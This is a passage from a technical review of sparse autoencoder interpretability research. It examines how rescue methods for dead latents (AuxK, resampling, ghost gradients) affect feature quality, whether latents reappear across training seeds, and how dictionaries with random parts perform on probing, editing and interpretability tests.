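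The comparison with random weights is more informative about whether resampling manufactures features. Both methods put dead latents back into use, so the advantage of resampling must come from the inputs it copies into them or from how strongly the new latents fire. A copied input probably makes a latent more likely to stay in use, because the latent's decoder vector starts out aligned with at least one badly reconstructed input, while a random vector is nearly perpendicular to most residuals. The comparison doesn't separate this effect from a lasting influence of the copied input on the latent's direction.

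Tang and colleagues used a much larger model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and found that resampling lowered the final loss. They trained dictionaries of 131,072 latents on layer 12 activations for 30,000 steps of 4,096 each, with and without resampling after step 5,000.

The run was short for a dictionary of this size. It used about 123 million activations, compared with 8 billion in Bricken and colleagues' study. A feature that occurs on 1 in 100,000 tokens would have appeared only about 1,200 times. Resampling may have lowered the loss by making more latents active early in training, and the other dictionary might have caught up with longer training. The loss curves also don't show what the additional latents represent.

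### Anthropic's changing view of ghost gradients

When Anthropic introduced ghost gradients in January 2024, its code had a bug that marked every latent as dead for the first part of training, so the ghost loss was applied to healthy latents too. In February, Anthropic reported that fixing the bug made the training loss worse. Some of the method's benefit may therefore have come from a better start to training rather than from reviving dead latents. Anthropic said it did not understand well when or why the method helped. It had seen a big improvement on one-layer models but little difference in initial experiments on larger ones.

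In March, after fixing other bugs and changing other parts of its training procedure, Anthropic no longer saw meaningful gains from several interventions it had recommended, and it revised its view of ghost gradients. In April, it published a recipe that used neither ghost gradients nor resampling, and said it had seen no improvement in loss from either. It left open whether resampling low-value latents, rather than dead ones, might help.

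Google DeepMind's interpretability team also tested ghost gradients and found they did worse than resampling. They became competitive after the team multiplied the ghost loss by the share of latents that were dead. With this change, when 1% of latents are dead, the ghost loss is 1% of the reconstruction loss rather than equal to it. The team saw no compelling reason to replace resampling as its default.

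These reports show that the effect of a rescue method depends heavily on the rest of the training recipe. A method that helps one autoencoder may be compensating for a poor initialisation or a bug, and fixing that problem can remove the benefit. Anthropic's changes of mind were mainly about whether rescue lowered the training loss, so they don't establish that revived latents were false. A revived latent can represent a real feature even if a better recipe would have found that feature without rescue.

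### A protein model with AuxK and with centring

Simon and colleagues compare rescue with prevention in ESM3, a protein model. At layer 24, about 75% of latents in the baseline were dead at the end of training. With AuxK, the share fell and levelled off at about 25%, while with centring it stayed near zero throughout training.

To see whether the latents were useful, Simon and colleagues counted how many of 187 known biological concepts at least one latent could detect with an F1 score above 0.7. The dictionaries in this comparison had 16 active latents per input.

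| Latents in the dictionary | Concepts found, baseline | Concepts found, centred |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

Making the baseline dictionary four times as large added 12 concepts, while centring the smallest one added 39. The number of live latents probably doesn't explain the whole difference. If about 75% of the largest baseline dictionary was dead here too, it had roughly 2,000 live latents. The smallest centred dictionary had about as many and detected 27 more concepts. The baseline's live latents were apparently worse at detecting concepts, as well as fewer for a given dictionary size. This fits the theory that they survive because they happen to align with the average activation, and then use capacity to reconstruct it.

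The table has no column for AuxK. In a dictionary of 8,192 latents, the drop from 75% to 25% dead means about 4,000 more latents were in use, but it doesn't show what they detected. When Simon and colleagues normalised each activation from the same layer to a standard scale instead of centring, about 20% of latents died, slightly fewer than with AuxK. Yet that dictionary found fewer concepts than the baseline, in which 75% had died. The number of live latents therefore can't substitute for the number of concepts found. This result doesn't predict how AuxK would have scored, because normalising also changes the activations that the dictionary has to reconstruct.

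The concept count is limited to 187 concepts that Simon and colleagues chose from a list of 833 because these had already shown at least moderate detection scores in another protein model, ESM2. The count also depends only on the best latent for each concept, so the largest centred dictionary could have found its 127 concepts with 127 latents or fewer, leaving more than 98% of its latents untested.

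A second measure, which covers more of the dictionary, uses a separate model to judge how similar a latent's most strongly activating inputs are to one another. On ESM3, the centred dictionary had twice as many latents scoring above 0.5 as a baseline of the same size. But if 75% of the baseline was dead here too, the centred dictionary had about four times as many live latents, and a smaller share of them would have scored above 0.5. Keeping more latents alive can therefore increase the number of poor latents as well as good ones.

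### Removing AuxK from language-model dictionaries

The most direct comparison with and without AuxK on language models comes from a study of a different problem. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, examined how the length of an activation affects which latents fire. An ordinary encoder takes a dot product, so a longer activation produces a stronger response even if its direction stays the same. Models such as Gemma and Qwen normalise activations before each layer's computation uses them, which removes most of the information about length. They therefore replaced the dot product with

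$$s_i(x)=e^{b}\,\lVert x-b_{\text{pre}}\rVert^{a}\cos(x-b_{\text{pre}},w_i)+b_{\text{enc},i},$$

where training adjusts $a$ and $b$. If $a=0$, only direction matters. If $a=1$, the score is proportional to an ordinary dot product with a unit-length encoder vector. In one version, each latent has its own $a$ and $b$.

To see how the score affects dead latents, they trained dictionaries without AuxK. On Gemma-2-2B, with 9,216 latents and 50 million tokens, the standard dictionary had 54%, 69% and 60% of its latents dead at layers 7, 13 and 19. AuxK eliminated dead latents at the same dictionary size and number of tokens. On Qwen3-8B without AuxK, 61%, 83% and 78% of latents were dead at layers 9, 18 and 27. The main dictionary with AuxK had no dead latents at layer 18, but it was four times as large and trained on ten times as many tokens, so the Qwen comparison is less exact.

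These deaths occurred even though the recipe starts the shared bias at the geometric median of the activations. Centring therefore doesn't always prevent dead latents in language models, which supports the suspicion that something other than the initial average caused the deaths in Gao and colleagues' dictionaries. The scoring rule is one possible cause, since at most 0.1% of latents died on Gemma-2-2B with the new score, even without AuxK.

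#### Are the additional live latents interpretable?

Naihin and Stambler trained dictionaries without AuxK, so they could compare one in which most latents had died with one in which most had survived on their own. After 100 million tokens, the standard dictionary had 3,529 live latents. The other, which chose latents by direction alone and restored the activation's length after decoding, had 16,332. A language model rated 1,000 latents from each dictionary and judged 82% of the standard sample and 80% of the other sample to be interpretable.

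The additional latents thus did about as well as the surviving latents in the standard dictionary. This counts against the idea that latents die because the model has nothing left for them to represent, since the places that dead latents occupy can hold latents that people find as meaningful as the others. The evidence is limited because Korznikov and colleagues found that partly random dictionaries can also get high ratings of this kind. It also doesn't test AuxK directly, since neither dictionary used it.

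Naihin and Stambler also report that only about 20% of latents were interpretable in their main dictionaries, which did use AuxK. The 20% and the 82% come from different tests, so they don't show that AuxK reduced interpretability. For the 20%, a language model wrote a description of each latent and then had to predict from it where the latent would fire. The 82% came from a rating on a scale of one to five. Only dictionaries that went through the same test are comparable, and the layer, dictionary size and length of training also affect the scores.

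#### Live latents that add little

The same study offers another way to distinguish whether latents survive from whether they are useful. For each of eight classification datasets, Naihin and Stambler looked for the individual latents that best identified labelled concepts, such as the language of a text or a person's profession. They repeated this with BatchTopK, TopK and AbsTopK, which keeps the activations with the largest absolute values on each token. All the dictionaries in this comparison had 65,536 latents and used AuxK.

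| Selection rule | Encoder score | Dead latents | Accuracy of the best latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | Dot product | 0% | 0.53 |
| BatchTopK | Cosine | 0% | 0.65 |
| TopK | Dot product | 92% | 0.73 |
| TopK | Dot product, unit-length encoder vectors | 81% | 0.65 |
| TopK | Cosine | 6% | 0.80 |
| AbsTopK | Dot product | 92% | 0.69 |
| AbsTopK | Dot product, unit-length encoder vectors | 0% | 0.67 |
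| AbsTopK | Cosine | 6% | 0.83 |

With AuxK, no latents were dead under BatchTopK, but 92% were dead under the other two rules. Differences in encoder vector length seem to be part of the reason, because a few latents with long vectors can be selected on most tokens. With AbsTopK, giving all the vectors the same length eliminated dead latents. This brought about 60,000 more latents into use, but the best one for each concept was no more accurate. Some improvement would be expected just from having more latents to choose from.

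Small differences in this table mean little. The dictionary in the first row scores 0.53 here, but dictionaries with nominally the same settings score 0.69 and 0.73 in two other comparisons in the paper. Variation this large could hide a modest benefit from the extra latents, but the table does not support the assumption that a dictionary with fewer dead latents detects concepts better.

In the main Qwen dictionary, live latents that don't detect concepts may be responding to the length of the activation vector. The dictionary used dot-product scoring and AuxK, and it had 64,450 live latents. Naihin and Stambler compared these with the latents of a cosine-scored dictionary, counting two as a match if they pointed in similar directions and fired on similar tokens. They found no match for 55,789. About 86% of the unmatched latents' activations fell on the quarter of tokens with the longest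 activation vectors. A classifier that could combine five latents had an accuracy of 0.78 with the matched latents alone, and adding the unmatched ones didn't change it.

These unmatched latents could plausibly be features that the training procedure created. They respond mainly to a quantity that the language model largely discards, and they make up most of the dictionary. A researcher who labelled one from the few tokens that activate it most might think it represents a concept. They could still carry information that the eight datasets don't test, as Naihin and Stambler acknowledge.

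At the same layer, 83% of latents died without AuxK, and about 87% of the live latents with it had no match. The similarity may be a coincidence rather than an effect of AuxK, because the two dictionaries differed in size and amount of training. The cosine-scored dictionary also used AuxK, but its unmatched latents had only 57% of their activations on the longest quarter of tokens, so the scoring rule accounts for at least part of the problem. AuxK may have kept the latents alive while the dot product determined what they responded to. Testing this would require knowing which of the 55,789 latents AuxK had revived.

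### Dictionaries trained without rescue

Naihin and Stambler write that all the major public recipes they know of include AuxK or an equivalent. Gao and colleagues' recipe includes AuxK. Bricken and colleagues use resampling, which overwrites weights instead of adding a loss, so their recipe fits only if resampling counts as an equivalent. Anthropic's April 2024 recipe is a clear exception. Gemma Scope is another, according to the account in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*.

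Anthropic counted a latent as dead if it did not fire on 10 million samples, and found that under 1% were dead. The recipe starts each encoder vector as a copy of its decoder vector. It raises the sparsity penalty from zero over the first 5% of training, so latents can learn a direction before the penalty reaches full strength. It also lets decoder vectors vary in length and includes that length in the penalty, which Anthropic considered the most important change. Both biases start at zero, so the recipe doesn't centre the activations.

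The resulting dictionaries worked reasonably well. One had 131,072 latents and described the residual stream of a four-layer model with about 33 active latents per input. Its reconstructions preserved about 90% of the layer's contribution to predicting text. Anthropic also reported no problems training dictionaries with several million latents.

The low number of dead latents is some indirect evidence about the ultralow-density cluster. A latent that fires independently on 1 in 10 million samples has a 37% chance of staying silent for 10 million samples. If more than about 3% of the dictionary had fired that rarely, more than 1% would have counted as dead. Any cluster at the density that Bricken and colleagues found in 2023 must therefore have been small or absent. This fits the explanation that a penalty applied too early caused the cluster, but Anthropic had also removed resampling and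 changed much else. The count would have missed a cluster that fired on 1 in a million samples, because its latents would almost never stay silent for 10 million.

According to Anthropic, the 2023 recipe often produced many dead latents or many nearly identical ones when the dictionary was large. Resampling could have caused the near-duplicates. It favours inputs with a high loss, so if one kind of input is especially hard to reconstruct, it can seed many dead latents with similar inputs. But duplicates could also have formed in other ways, and Anthropic's summary doesn't separate the effect of resampling from the effects of the other changes.

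Rescue may be more necessary in larger dictionaries, such as the one Gao and colleagues cite, which has 34 million latents, most of them dead. Anthropic's 2025 recipe includes a weak term that acts on silent latents, so the company didn't abandon interventions permanently.

Dictionaries trained without rescue can still serve as a check on those trained with it. If a dictionary trained with AuxK has a latent for deadlines, and one trained on the same activations without any rescue contains the same direction, AuxK can't be the only reason that researchers see a deadline feature. The match wouldn't establish that the model has a deadline unit, because the sparsity penalty could have caused both dictionaries to merge dates with obligations. A missing match would be harder to interpret. The second dictionary might lack the latent because the direction was never a feature of the model, or because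 the latent that could have learned it died.

### What totals leave out about individual latents

Most of these comparisons rely on the training loss and the number of dead latents. A lower loss shows that a dictionary meets its training objective better, but true features don't always give the lowest loss. As the earlier example of dates and obligations suggests, reviving a latent as a mixture can lower the loss as much as reviving it as a true feature.

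The number of dead latents depends on how long researchers wait for a latent to fire. Simon and colleagues used 100,000 held-out examples for their final counts, and Anthropic used 10 million samples. A latent that fires once in a million inputs would have about a 90% chance of counting as dead in the shorter test and almost no chance in the longer one. The shorter test seems adequate for the models Simon and colleagues studied, because the death rates in those models stopped changing at around 100,000 examples. But death rates from different studies are not directly comparable, and a method can reduce the count by making latents fire just often enough to avoid being counted as dead.

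Neither number can be used to identify the latents that rescue revived. On synthetic data, Simon and colleagues did track individual latents, plotting each one's highest pre-activation during training by whether it started alive or dead. The plots show when latents revived, but not how well they then matched true features. The comparisons on real models described here report results for whole dictionaries, or for latents grouped by other criteria, such as firing rate or matches with another dictionary. The averages could still improve if rescue produced 500 false features alongside 5,000 true ones.

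The missing information would be easy to record. Training code already has to identify dead latents to rescue them, so it could store when each latent died and when it fired again. Researchers could then compare revived latents with latents in the same dictionary that had never died. They would need to match the latents by firing rate, because rare features are harder to learn whether or not a latent has died.

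Knowing how long before the end of training each latent revived would help identify the cause. Ordinary training has longer to correct a latent that revives early, so distortion caused by the rescue step should be most common among latents that revived shortly before training ended. If the distortion were equally common among early revivals and latents that had never died, the sparsity penalty or the scoring rule would be a more likely cause.

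## Whether the same features return in a new training run

Researchers can test individual latents by training the dictionary again from a different random seed, the number that sets the initial weights, and checking which latents return. A latent should return if the language model's activations strongly favour its direction, but not if it exists only because of accidents in one run, such as where it started or when a rescue method revived it. The test can mislead, because the ultralow-density cluster kept its encoder direction under a new seed although its latents represented no concept, and because a run can miss a real feature that is rare or hard to learn.

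### When two latents count as the same

Latents have no fixed order, so researchers match them by direction. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, pair the latents of two dictionaries one-to-one to maximize total cosine similarity. They do this once with the encoder vectors and once with the decoder vectors. They call a latent "shared" if both pairings give it the same partner and both similarities are at least 0.7.

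Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, use only the decoder vectors and look for the nearest latent in the other dictionary. Repeating this over $N$ further runs gives an estimate of each latent's reappearance probability:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\Big[\max_j \cos\big(d_i,\, d_j^{(k)}\big)\ge 0.7\Big],$$

where $d_j^{(k)}$ is decoder vector $j$ in run $k$. They call a latent stable if $\hat{p}_i$ is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05.

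Two random directions in 768 dimensions almost never have a similarity of 0.7. But a threshold of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45 degrees, which is enough to hide the distortions that rescue might cause. The direction "obligation minus date", which AuxK produced in an earlier example, has a similarity of 0.707 with the true feature, "obligation". If one run learned the true feature and another learned the distorted one, both rules could count them as the same latent. "Date" would also match an equal mixture of "date" and "obligation".

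### How many latents return

Paulo and Belrose trained dictionaries of 131,072 latents on a layer of Llama 3 8B and found that two runs with different random seeds shared only 30% of their latents. With 32,768 latents on the smaller model Pythia-160M, two runs shared 42%, even though they saw the same data in the same order. Across nine Pythia runs, about 35% of the latents in one dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. If every latent had an independent 42% chance of returning in each run, only about 1% would have been missing from all eight. Latents therefore vary widely in how often they return, with some returning in most runs and others in almost none.

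A latent that doesn't return in a new run can still look meaningful. One such latent fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its explanation predicted its activity well, with a score of 0.865, but its similarity to the latent paired with it in the other run was only 0.10. On average, though, latents shared by more runs were easier to interpret.

The share of latents matched between training runs usually falls as dictionaries get larger. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) trained a dictionary of 15 latents on sentences from a model's reasoning. On average, 93.3% of the latents matched across five seeds. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) studied embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. It matched 91.8% of latents in a dictionary of 512,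 87.0% in one of 4,096 and 54.5% in one of 32,768. The largest dictionary also had 64 active latents per input rather than 32, so size may not explain the whole drop. The number of matched latents still rose, from about 470 in the smallest dictionary to about 17,900 in the largest.

Peng and colleagues explain the pattern with a theory in which activations are sums of fixed true features. They prove that a near-optimal dictionary too small to hold all the features still recovers the most common ones. The proof assumes that the dictionary allows the right number of active latents and that no two features always occur together. It guarantees recovery only for features that are common compared with all the left-out features combined. Under this theory, the unmatched latents come mostly from the rarer features, which the guarantee doesn't cover. As support, they report that about 70% of the latents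 in their 4,096-latent dictionaries had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 latents. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their latents.

Size doesn't always have this effect. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, the unstable share rose from 6.2% to 46.8% on layer 7 of Pythia-160M but fell from 8.0% to 5.1% on layer 7 of GPT-2.

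#### The amount of training data

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the amount of training data instead of the seed. They trained dictionaries on 5, 25 and 50 million activations from Gemma-2-2B and compared them with a reference trained on 500 million. Under Paulo and Belrose's strict rule, BatchTopK dictionaries shared 2%, 17% and 29% of their latents with the reference, and ReLU dictionaries shared 28%, 41% and 47%. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 25 million activations, so a dictionary can reconstruct accurately long before its latents stop changing.

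These runs apparently began from the same initial weights. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the latent has the same index in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the initial weights differed. If the runs did share them, starting from the same weights doesn't guarantee that two runs will learn the same latents.

The result also gives a rough idea of how much training a revived latent may need. A latent revived with 50 million activations left in training gets no more data than the latents in these short runs, and fewer than half of those matched the reference. The revived latent may settle faster, though, because the rest of its dictionary is already well trained.

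#### The rule that selects active latents

Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU dictionaries were more stable than TopK ones on GPT-2. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same on GPT-2's layer 7, with 16,384 latents in every dictionary:

| Dictionary | Active latents per input | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
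| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |

ReLU dictionaries reconstruct less well than TopK ones with a similar number of active latents, but their greater stability doesn't depend on worse reconstruction. The second ReLU dictionary explains almost as much variance as the first TopK one and has about a ninth as many unstable latents.

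A more stable dictionary is not necessarily more accurate. A sparsity penalty favours some dictionaries over others that reconstruct equally well, so the result depends less on the random seed. But if the penalty favours a merged latent, as in some of the earlier examples, every ReLU run could learn that latent, and it would count as stable. TopK dictionaries lack this penalty, and a larger $k$ allows more ways to describe the same activation, which is consistent with their lower stability when more latents are active.

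### What unstable latents do

The most detailed evidence comes from Gerasimov and colleagues, who trained 96 TopK dictionaries on layer 7 of GPT-2, with 64 active latents per input. They took one dictionary as the reference and looked for its latents in the other 95. A latent reappeared with an average probability of about 0.75. Many latents returned in nearly every run, while a smaller, separate group returned in almost none.

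The unstable share fell at first with longer training, but levelled off at about 8% by 10 billion tokens. Latents that revived too late for ordinary training to correct them therefore probably account for little of the instability, unless latents kept dying and reviving at a steady rate throughout training.

Unstable latents fired less often, on an average of 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable ones. They also responded more often to spelling. 39% of their machine-written explanations contained the word "substring", as in "words starting with the substring 'Tro'", compared with 11% for stable latents. Explanations of stable latents more often described phrases and grammatical roles.

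To measure how much the two groups matter, the researchers deleted either random stable latents from the reconstruction or four times as many unstable ones. They chose the larger number to compensate for the unstable latents' lower firing rate. At the average rates, this removed about 1.6 times as many activations as deleting the stable ones. Deleting the stable latents still damaged the reconstruction much more. It also did more damage to GPT-2's next-word predictions when the researchers substituted the edited reconstruction for the real activations.

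Unstable latents thus fire less often and contribute less each time they fire. This weakens the use claim for unstable latents as a group, but individual ones may be exceptions. A latent for an unusual spelling could matter a great deal on the few words that contain it but hardly affect an average over all text.

### Different latents in the same region

A latent that fails to return may belong to a group whose members change between runs while the group still covers the same part of activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by computing the main directions of variation among the unstable decoder vectors in one run. Those directions described the unstable vectors in another run almost as well as that run's own directions did. A simple classifier trained to recognise unstable decoder vectors in one run also worked about equally well in others. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality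 Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) also supports this, reporting a similarity of 0.92, where 1 is a perfect correspondence, between the feature spaces of two dictionaries trained from different seeds on a small language model.

However, the shared subspace is large. The unstable vectors had an effective rank of roughly 450 to 500, or 59 to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for equally large sets of stable vectors. A random direction would have about 60% of its squared length inside a 450-dimensional subspace, so finding the same subspace in two runs is much weaker evidence of a common structure than it would be if the subspace had only two or three dimensions.

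The researchers also built synthetic data to show how a shared region could produce unstable latents. They placed 80 features in general directions in a 32-dimensional space and confined another 20 to a single plane. TopK dictionaries recovered the 80 in nearly every run, but the latents for the other 20 reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25.

Rotation within the plane can't explain most of those failures. If each run had 20 latents at random angles in the plane, more than 99% of them would have had a neighbour in another run within the 45 degrees the rule allows. The runs must have had fewer latents in the plane, or latents that pointed partly out of it. Some of the unstable latents in this experiment may therefore mix features from the plane with others, which would make them wrong rather than just different.

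The residuals still contained information about the missing directions. The researchers took inputs on which exactly one unstable latent fired, added its output back to the residual, and clustered the results. The cluster centres were closer to the true features than the original latents were. Training on the residual alone, as AuxK does, would leave out the part the unstable latent had already reconstructed.

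#### Could AuxK create the shared region?

AuxK could also explain the reproducible subspace. If the live latents in every run learn the same common features, they probably leave similar errors. AuxK would then steer dead latents towards the same subspace in each run, while the random initialization would determine their exact directions.

Gerasimov and colleagues used AuxK but didn't record which latents it revived, so their results can't rule this out. They counted a latent as dead after 20 batches without firing, or about 164,000 tokens, while Gao and colleagues typically wait 10 million tokens. A latent that fires at random on 1 in 100,000 tokens has about a 19% chance of not firing in 164,000 tokens, so AuxK must have repeatedly trained some latents that rarely fired but were working properly.

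Their ReLU results suggest that AuxK alone isn't enough to cause the instability. They describe the auxiliary loss as part of the general training setup, so the ReLU dictionaries apparently used it too, yet almost none of the ReLU latents were unstable. But the ReLU dictionaries may have had few dead latents to revive, in which case AuxK would have had little effect.

### A dictionary built from latents that return

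Gerasimov and colleagues also used the repeated runs to build better starting points. They pooled the decoder vectors from several dictionaries, removed near-duplicates, and started a new dictionary from the 16,384 directions that had returned most often. After training on only about 2 million tokens, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary dictionary. A dictionary started from the least reproducible directions did worse than one started from random weights and trained for the same time.

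On standard tests, the pooled dictionary was slightly better at detecting known concepts with one latent (0.673 against 0.656) and at interpretability (0.850 against 0.818). It was slightly worse on two tests of targeted edits. Researchers can therefore discard most unstable latents without much loss in the dictionary's overall performance.

The additional training moved some latents towards less reproducible directions, apparently because those directions helped reconstruction. This suggests that the directions are not pure noise, though they could still be mixtures.

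Pooling protects against errors specific to one run, but not against errors the training procedure produces in every run. If AuxK tilted a latent the same way in all the source dictionaries, the tilted version would have a high reappearance probability and would enter the pooled dictionary.

### Crowded latents return more often

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether one run is enough to predict which latents will return in another. They measured crowding as the average similarity between a latent's decoder vector and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. More crowded latents tended to be more stable. They had expected the opposite, because a crowded region might allow many alternative sets of directions. On Pythia-70M, ranking latents by crowding placed a random stable latent above a random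 unstable one 82% of the time, compared with 61% for firing rate. Combining six measurements gave 87%.

Latents in crowded regions might pass the 0.7 threshold by matching any nearby direction. To check this, Lim and colleagues compared when the matched latents fired. The median correlation between their activations was 0.90, while a latent's activations had almost no correlation with those of its second-nearest latent in the other run. Agreement was strongest in the most crowded regions.

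They present this as evidence that a match is not just an arbitrary direction in a shared subspace. The evidence is good for stable latents, which are the ones they tested. Gerasimov and colleagues' argument is mainly about latents with no match, which could still be alternative descriptions of one region.

A crowded latent, meaning one that points in a similar direction to others, is not necessarily one of the model's own units. Peng and colleagues suggest that related latents often point in similar directions because they share a component. In one of their smaller dictionaries, latents for words starting with "ab", "ap" and "as" each contained part of a general direction for words starting with "a". The median similarity between latents for such prefixes was 0.14 in a dictionary of 32,768 latents and 0.01 in one of 131,072. If Lim and colleagues' crowded latents also share components, some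 may be mixtures that every run learns because the dictionary is too small to separate the parts.

AuxK did not ensure that latents were stable in these experiments. With 256 active latents per input, 69% of latents were dead despite AuxK, and only about 16% of the live ones were stable. With 64 active latents per input, almost none were dead and 64% were stable. Near-duplicates were rare in both cases, so AuxK does not seem to have filled these dictionaries with copies of existing latents.

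### False features or different descriptions

If the deadline latent does not return in a new run, it may be a false feature that the first run happened to produce. Or the new run may have produced different latents for the same region, such as one for dates and one for obligations.

If the latent is false, the own-unit claim fails and the use claim is doubtful. The presence claim then depends on whether the label is accurate, because the label may fit the latent's few strongest examples but not the rest of its activity. If the runs only describe the region differently, the presence claim holds, and later computation may well use the information. But the model would then depend on the region rather than on the particular direction that one dictionary assigned to "deadline", so the own-unit claim would still be doubtful.

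The shared subspace moderately supports the second reading, and the weak effect of deleting unstable latents is consistent with both readings. The synthetic experiment suggests that both can be true at once, because a run may find the right region and still learn incorrect mixtures within it. A single explanation should not be applied to every unstable latent.

Some differences between runs may also come from which latents fire rather than which directions exist. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, trained TopK dictionaries on two adjacent layers of Pythia-70M from six seeds. Li used attribution graphs, which predict how changing one latent affects the latents in the next layer. Much of a graph disappeared when Li transferred it to another run and kept only the latents active there. The missing part lay on latents just below the TopK cutoff, so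 a latent can have a counterpart in another run that narrowly fails to fire on the same input.

### Letting latents die

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, tried nearly the opposite of reviving dormant units. They added a penalty on the size of the weights, which caused about 90% of the latents in a TopK dictionary to collapse. The share of surviving latents common to three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%.

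In the dictionary with 40 active latents per input, 1,699 of 16,384 latents remained after the penalty. At these rates, the number of shared latents rose from at most about 330 to about 600, so the penalty did more than remove latents that would not have returned. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that most of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, but they didn't train an ordinary dictionary of that size to check.

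The researchers could not obtain a valid explanation for 115 of 300 sampled survivors, whereas all 300 latents sampled from the ordinary dictionary had one. But among latents with explanations, adding a survivor's decoder vector to the model's activations produced text related to the expected concept 13% of the time, compared with 6% for the ordinary dictionary. Keeping every latent alive may therefore lower the share that returns, but this experiment can't separate the effect of rescuing latents from that of dictionary size.

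### The same rescue method in every run

Agreement between seeds can't expose a bias that all the runs share, and most of these studies used the same rescue method in every run they compared:

| Study | Main difference between matched runs | Rescue method |
|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Seed | Not stated |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | Seed | AuxK, after about 164,000 silent tokens |
| Lim and colleagues | Seed | AuxK with a weight of 1/32 |
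| Peng and colleagues | Seed | AuxK with a weight of 1/4 |
| Li | Seed or order of the data | Auxiliary loss with one weight throughout |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Amount of data | AuxK with a weight of 1/32 for BatchTopK |

Training dictionaries with the same procedure is not enough to make them learn the same features. When Gerasimov and colleagues applied their procedure to a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, even though many latents still received high interpretability scores. The stable latents in the ordinary experiment must therefore depend on something GPT-2 learned. But AuxK could still distort what the dictionary extracts from GPT-2, and do so in the same way each time.

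Peng and colleagues provide limited evidence that many latents don't depend on exactly how strongly AuxK revives dead ones. Their largest dictionary for Google's Gemini embedding model used an AuxK weight of 1, four times their usual value, because too many latents otherwise stayed dead. Nearly 73% of the latents in the 4,096-latent dictionary still had a match in every larger dictionary, including this one. The dictionaries also differed in size, and some in the number of active latents and length of training, so the unmatched latents are weak evidence about AuxK's effect.

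None of these studies changed the rescue method while keeping the seed fixed and then matched the latents. Naihin and Stambler switched AuxK off, but they compared dead latents and reconstruction, not which directions remained. A direct test would train dictionaries from the same initial weights, on the same data in the same order, with and without AuxK. It would also need pairs that share a rescue method and differ only in a minor detail such as data order, because small changes during training can lead to different latents. If AuxK shapes the features, the dictionaries trained with and without it should differ more than those pairs do, especially among the latents that AuxK revived.

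## Random controls and tests of causal effect

Retraining cannot reveal a distortion that every run shares, so researchers also test individual dictionaries. They check whether a language model can label the latents, whether a single latent detects a known concept, and whether editing latents changes the output of the model being studied as expected. A manufactured latent might pass all of these tests. Researchers can check this by running the same tests on dictionaries with deliberately random parts.

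### Three dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues trained such dictionaries on 500 million tokens each, with 73,728 latents for Gemma-2-2B and 131,072 for Llama-3-8B. They built three kinds:

- The frozen decoder keeps every decoder vector at its random starting value, while the encoder learns as usual. What a latent adds to the reconstruction is arbitrary, but when it fires is learned.
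- The frozen encoder keeps every encoder vector at its random starting value, while the firing thresholds and the decoder learn. When a latent fires is largely arbitrary, but what it adds is learned.
- The soft-frozen decoder lets each decoder vector turn, as long as its cosine similarity with its starting value stays at 0.8 or above.

The table gives their averages over three seeds for BatchTopK dictionaries with 160 active latents per input. The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only one latent, the one that best separates examples of a concept from other examples. Guessing would score 0.5.

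| Model and layer | Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, 12 | Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| | Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| | Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| | Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3-8B, 16 | Fully trained | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| | Soft-frozen decoder | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| | Frozen decoder | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
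| | Frozen encoder | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.49 |

The editing score comes from RAVEL, a benchmark of factual edits. An edit replaces the values of some latents on the word "Paris" with their values on "Tokyo". After a good edit, the model outputs Japan as the country Paris is in but still outputs French as the language spoken there. The score is the average of how well the edit changes the target fact and how well it leaves the other facts unchanged.

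The editing score averages two parts, and an edit that did nothing would score about 0 on the first and 1 on the second, for an average of about 0.5. One failed JumpReLU dictionary on Llama explained none of the variance and had a probing score at chance, yet its editing score was 0.49. The Llama editing scores are therefore not very informative, because even the fully trained dictionary hardly beats an edit with no effect. On Gemma the fully trained dictionary scores well above 0.5, but the frozen decoder scores only 0.55.

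The interpretability test had a language model describe each of 200 latents from the texts that activated it most, then predict from the description which of 100 other texts would activate it. On Gemma, the predictions were right 90% of the time for the fully trained BatchTopK dictionary and 88% for the soft-frozen one. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 70%. One latent in these partly random dictionaries was still described as "time-related expressions indicating future events and deadlines".

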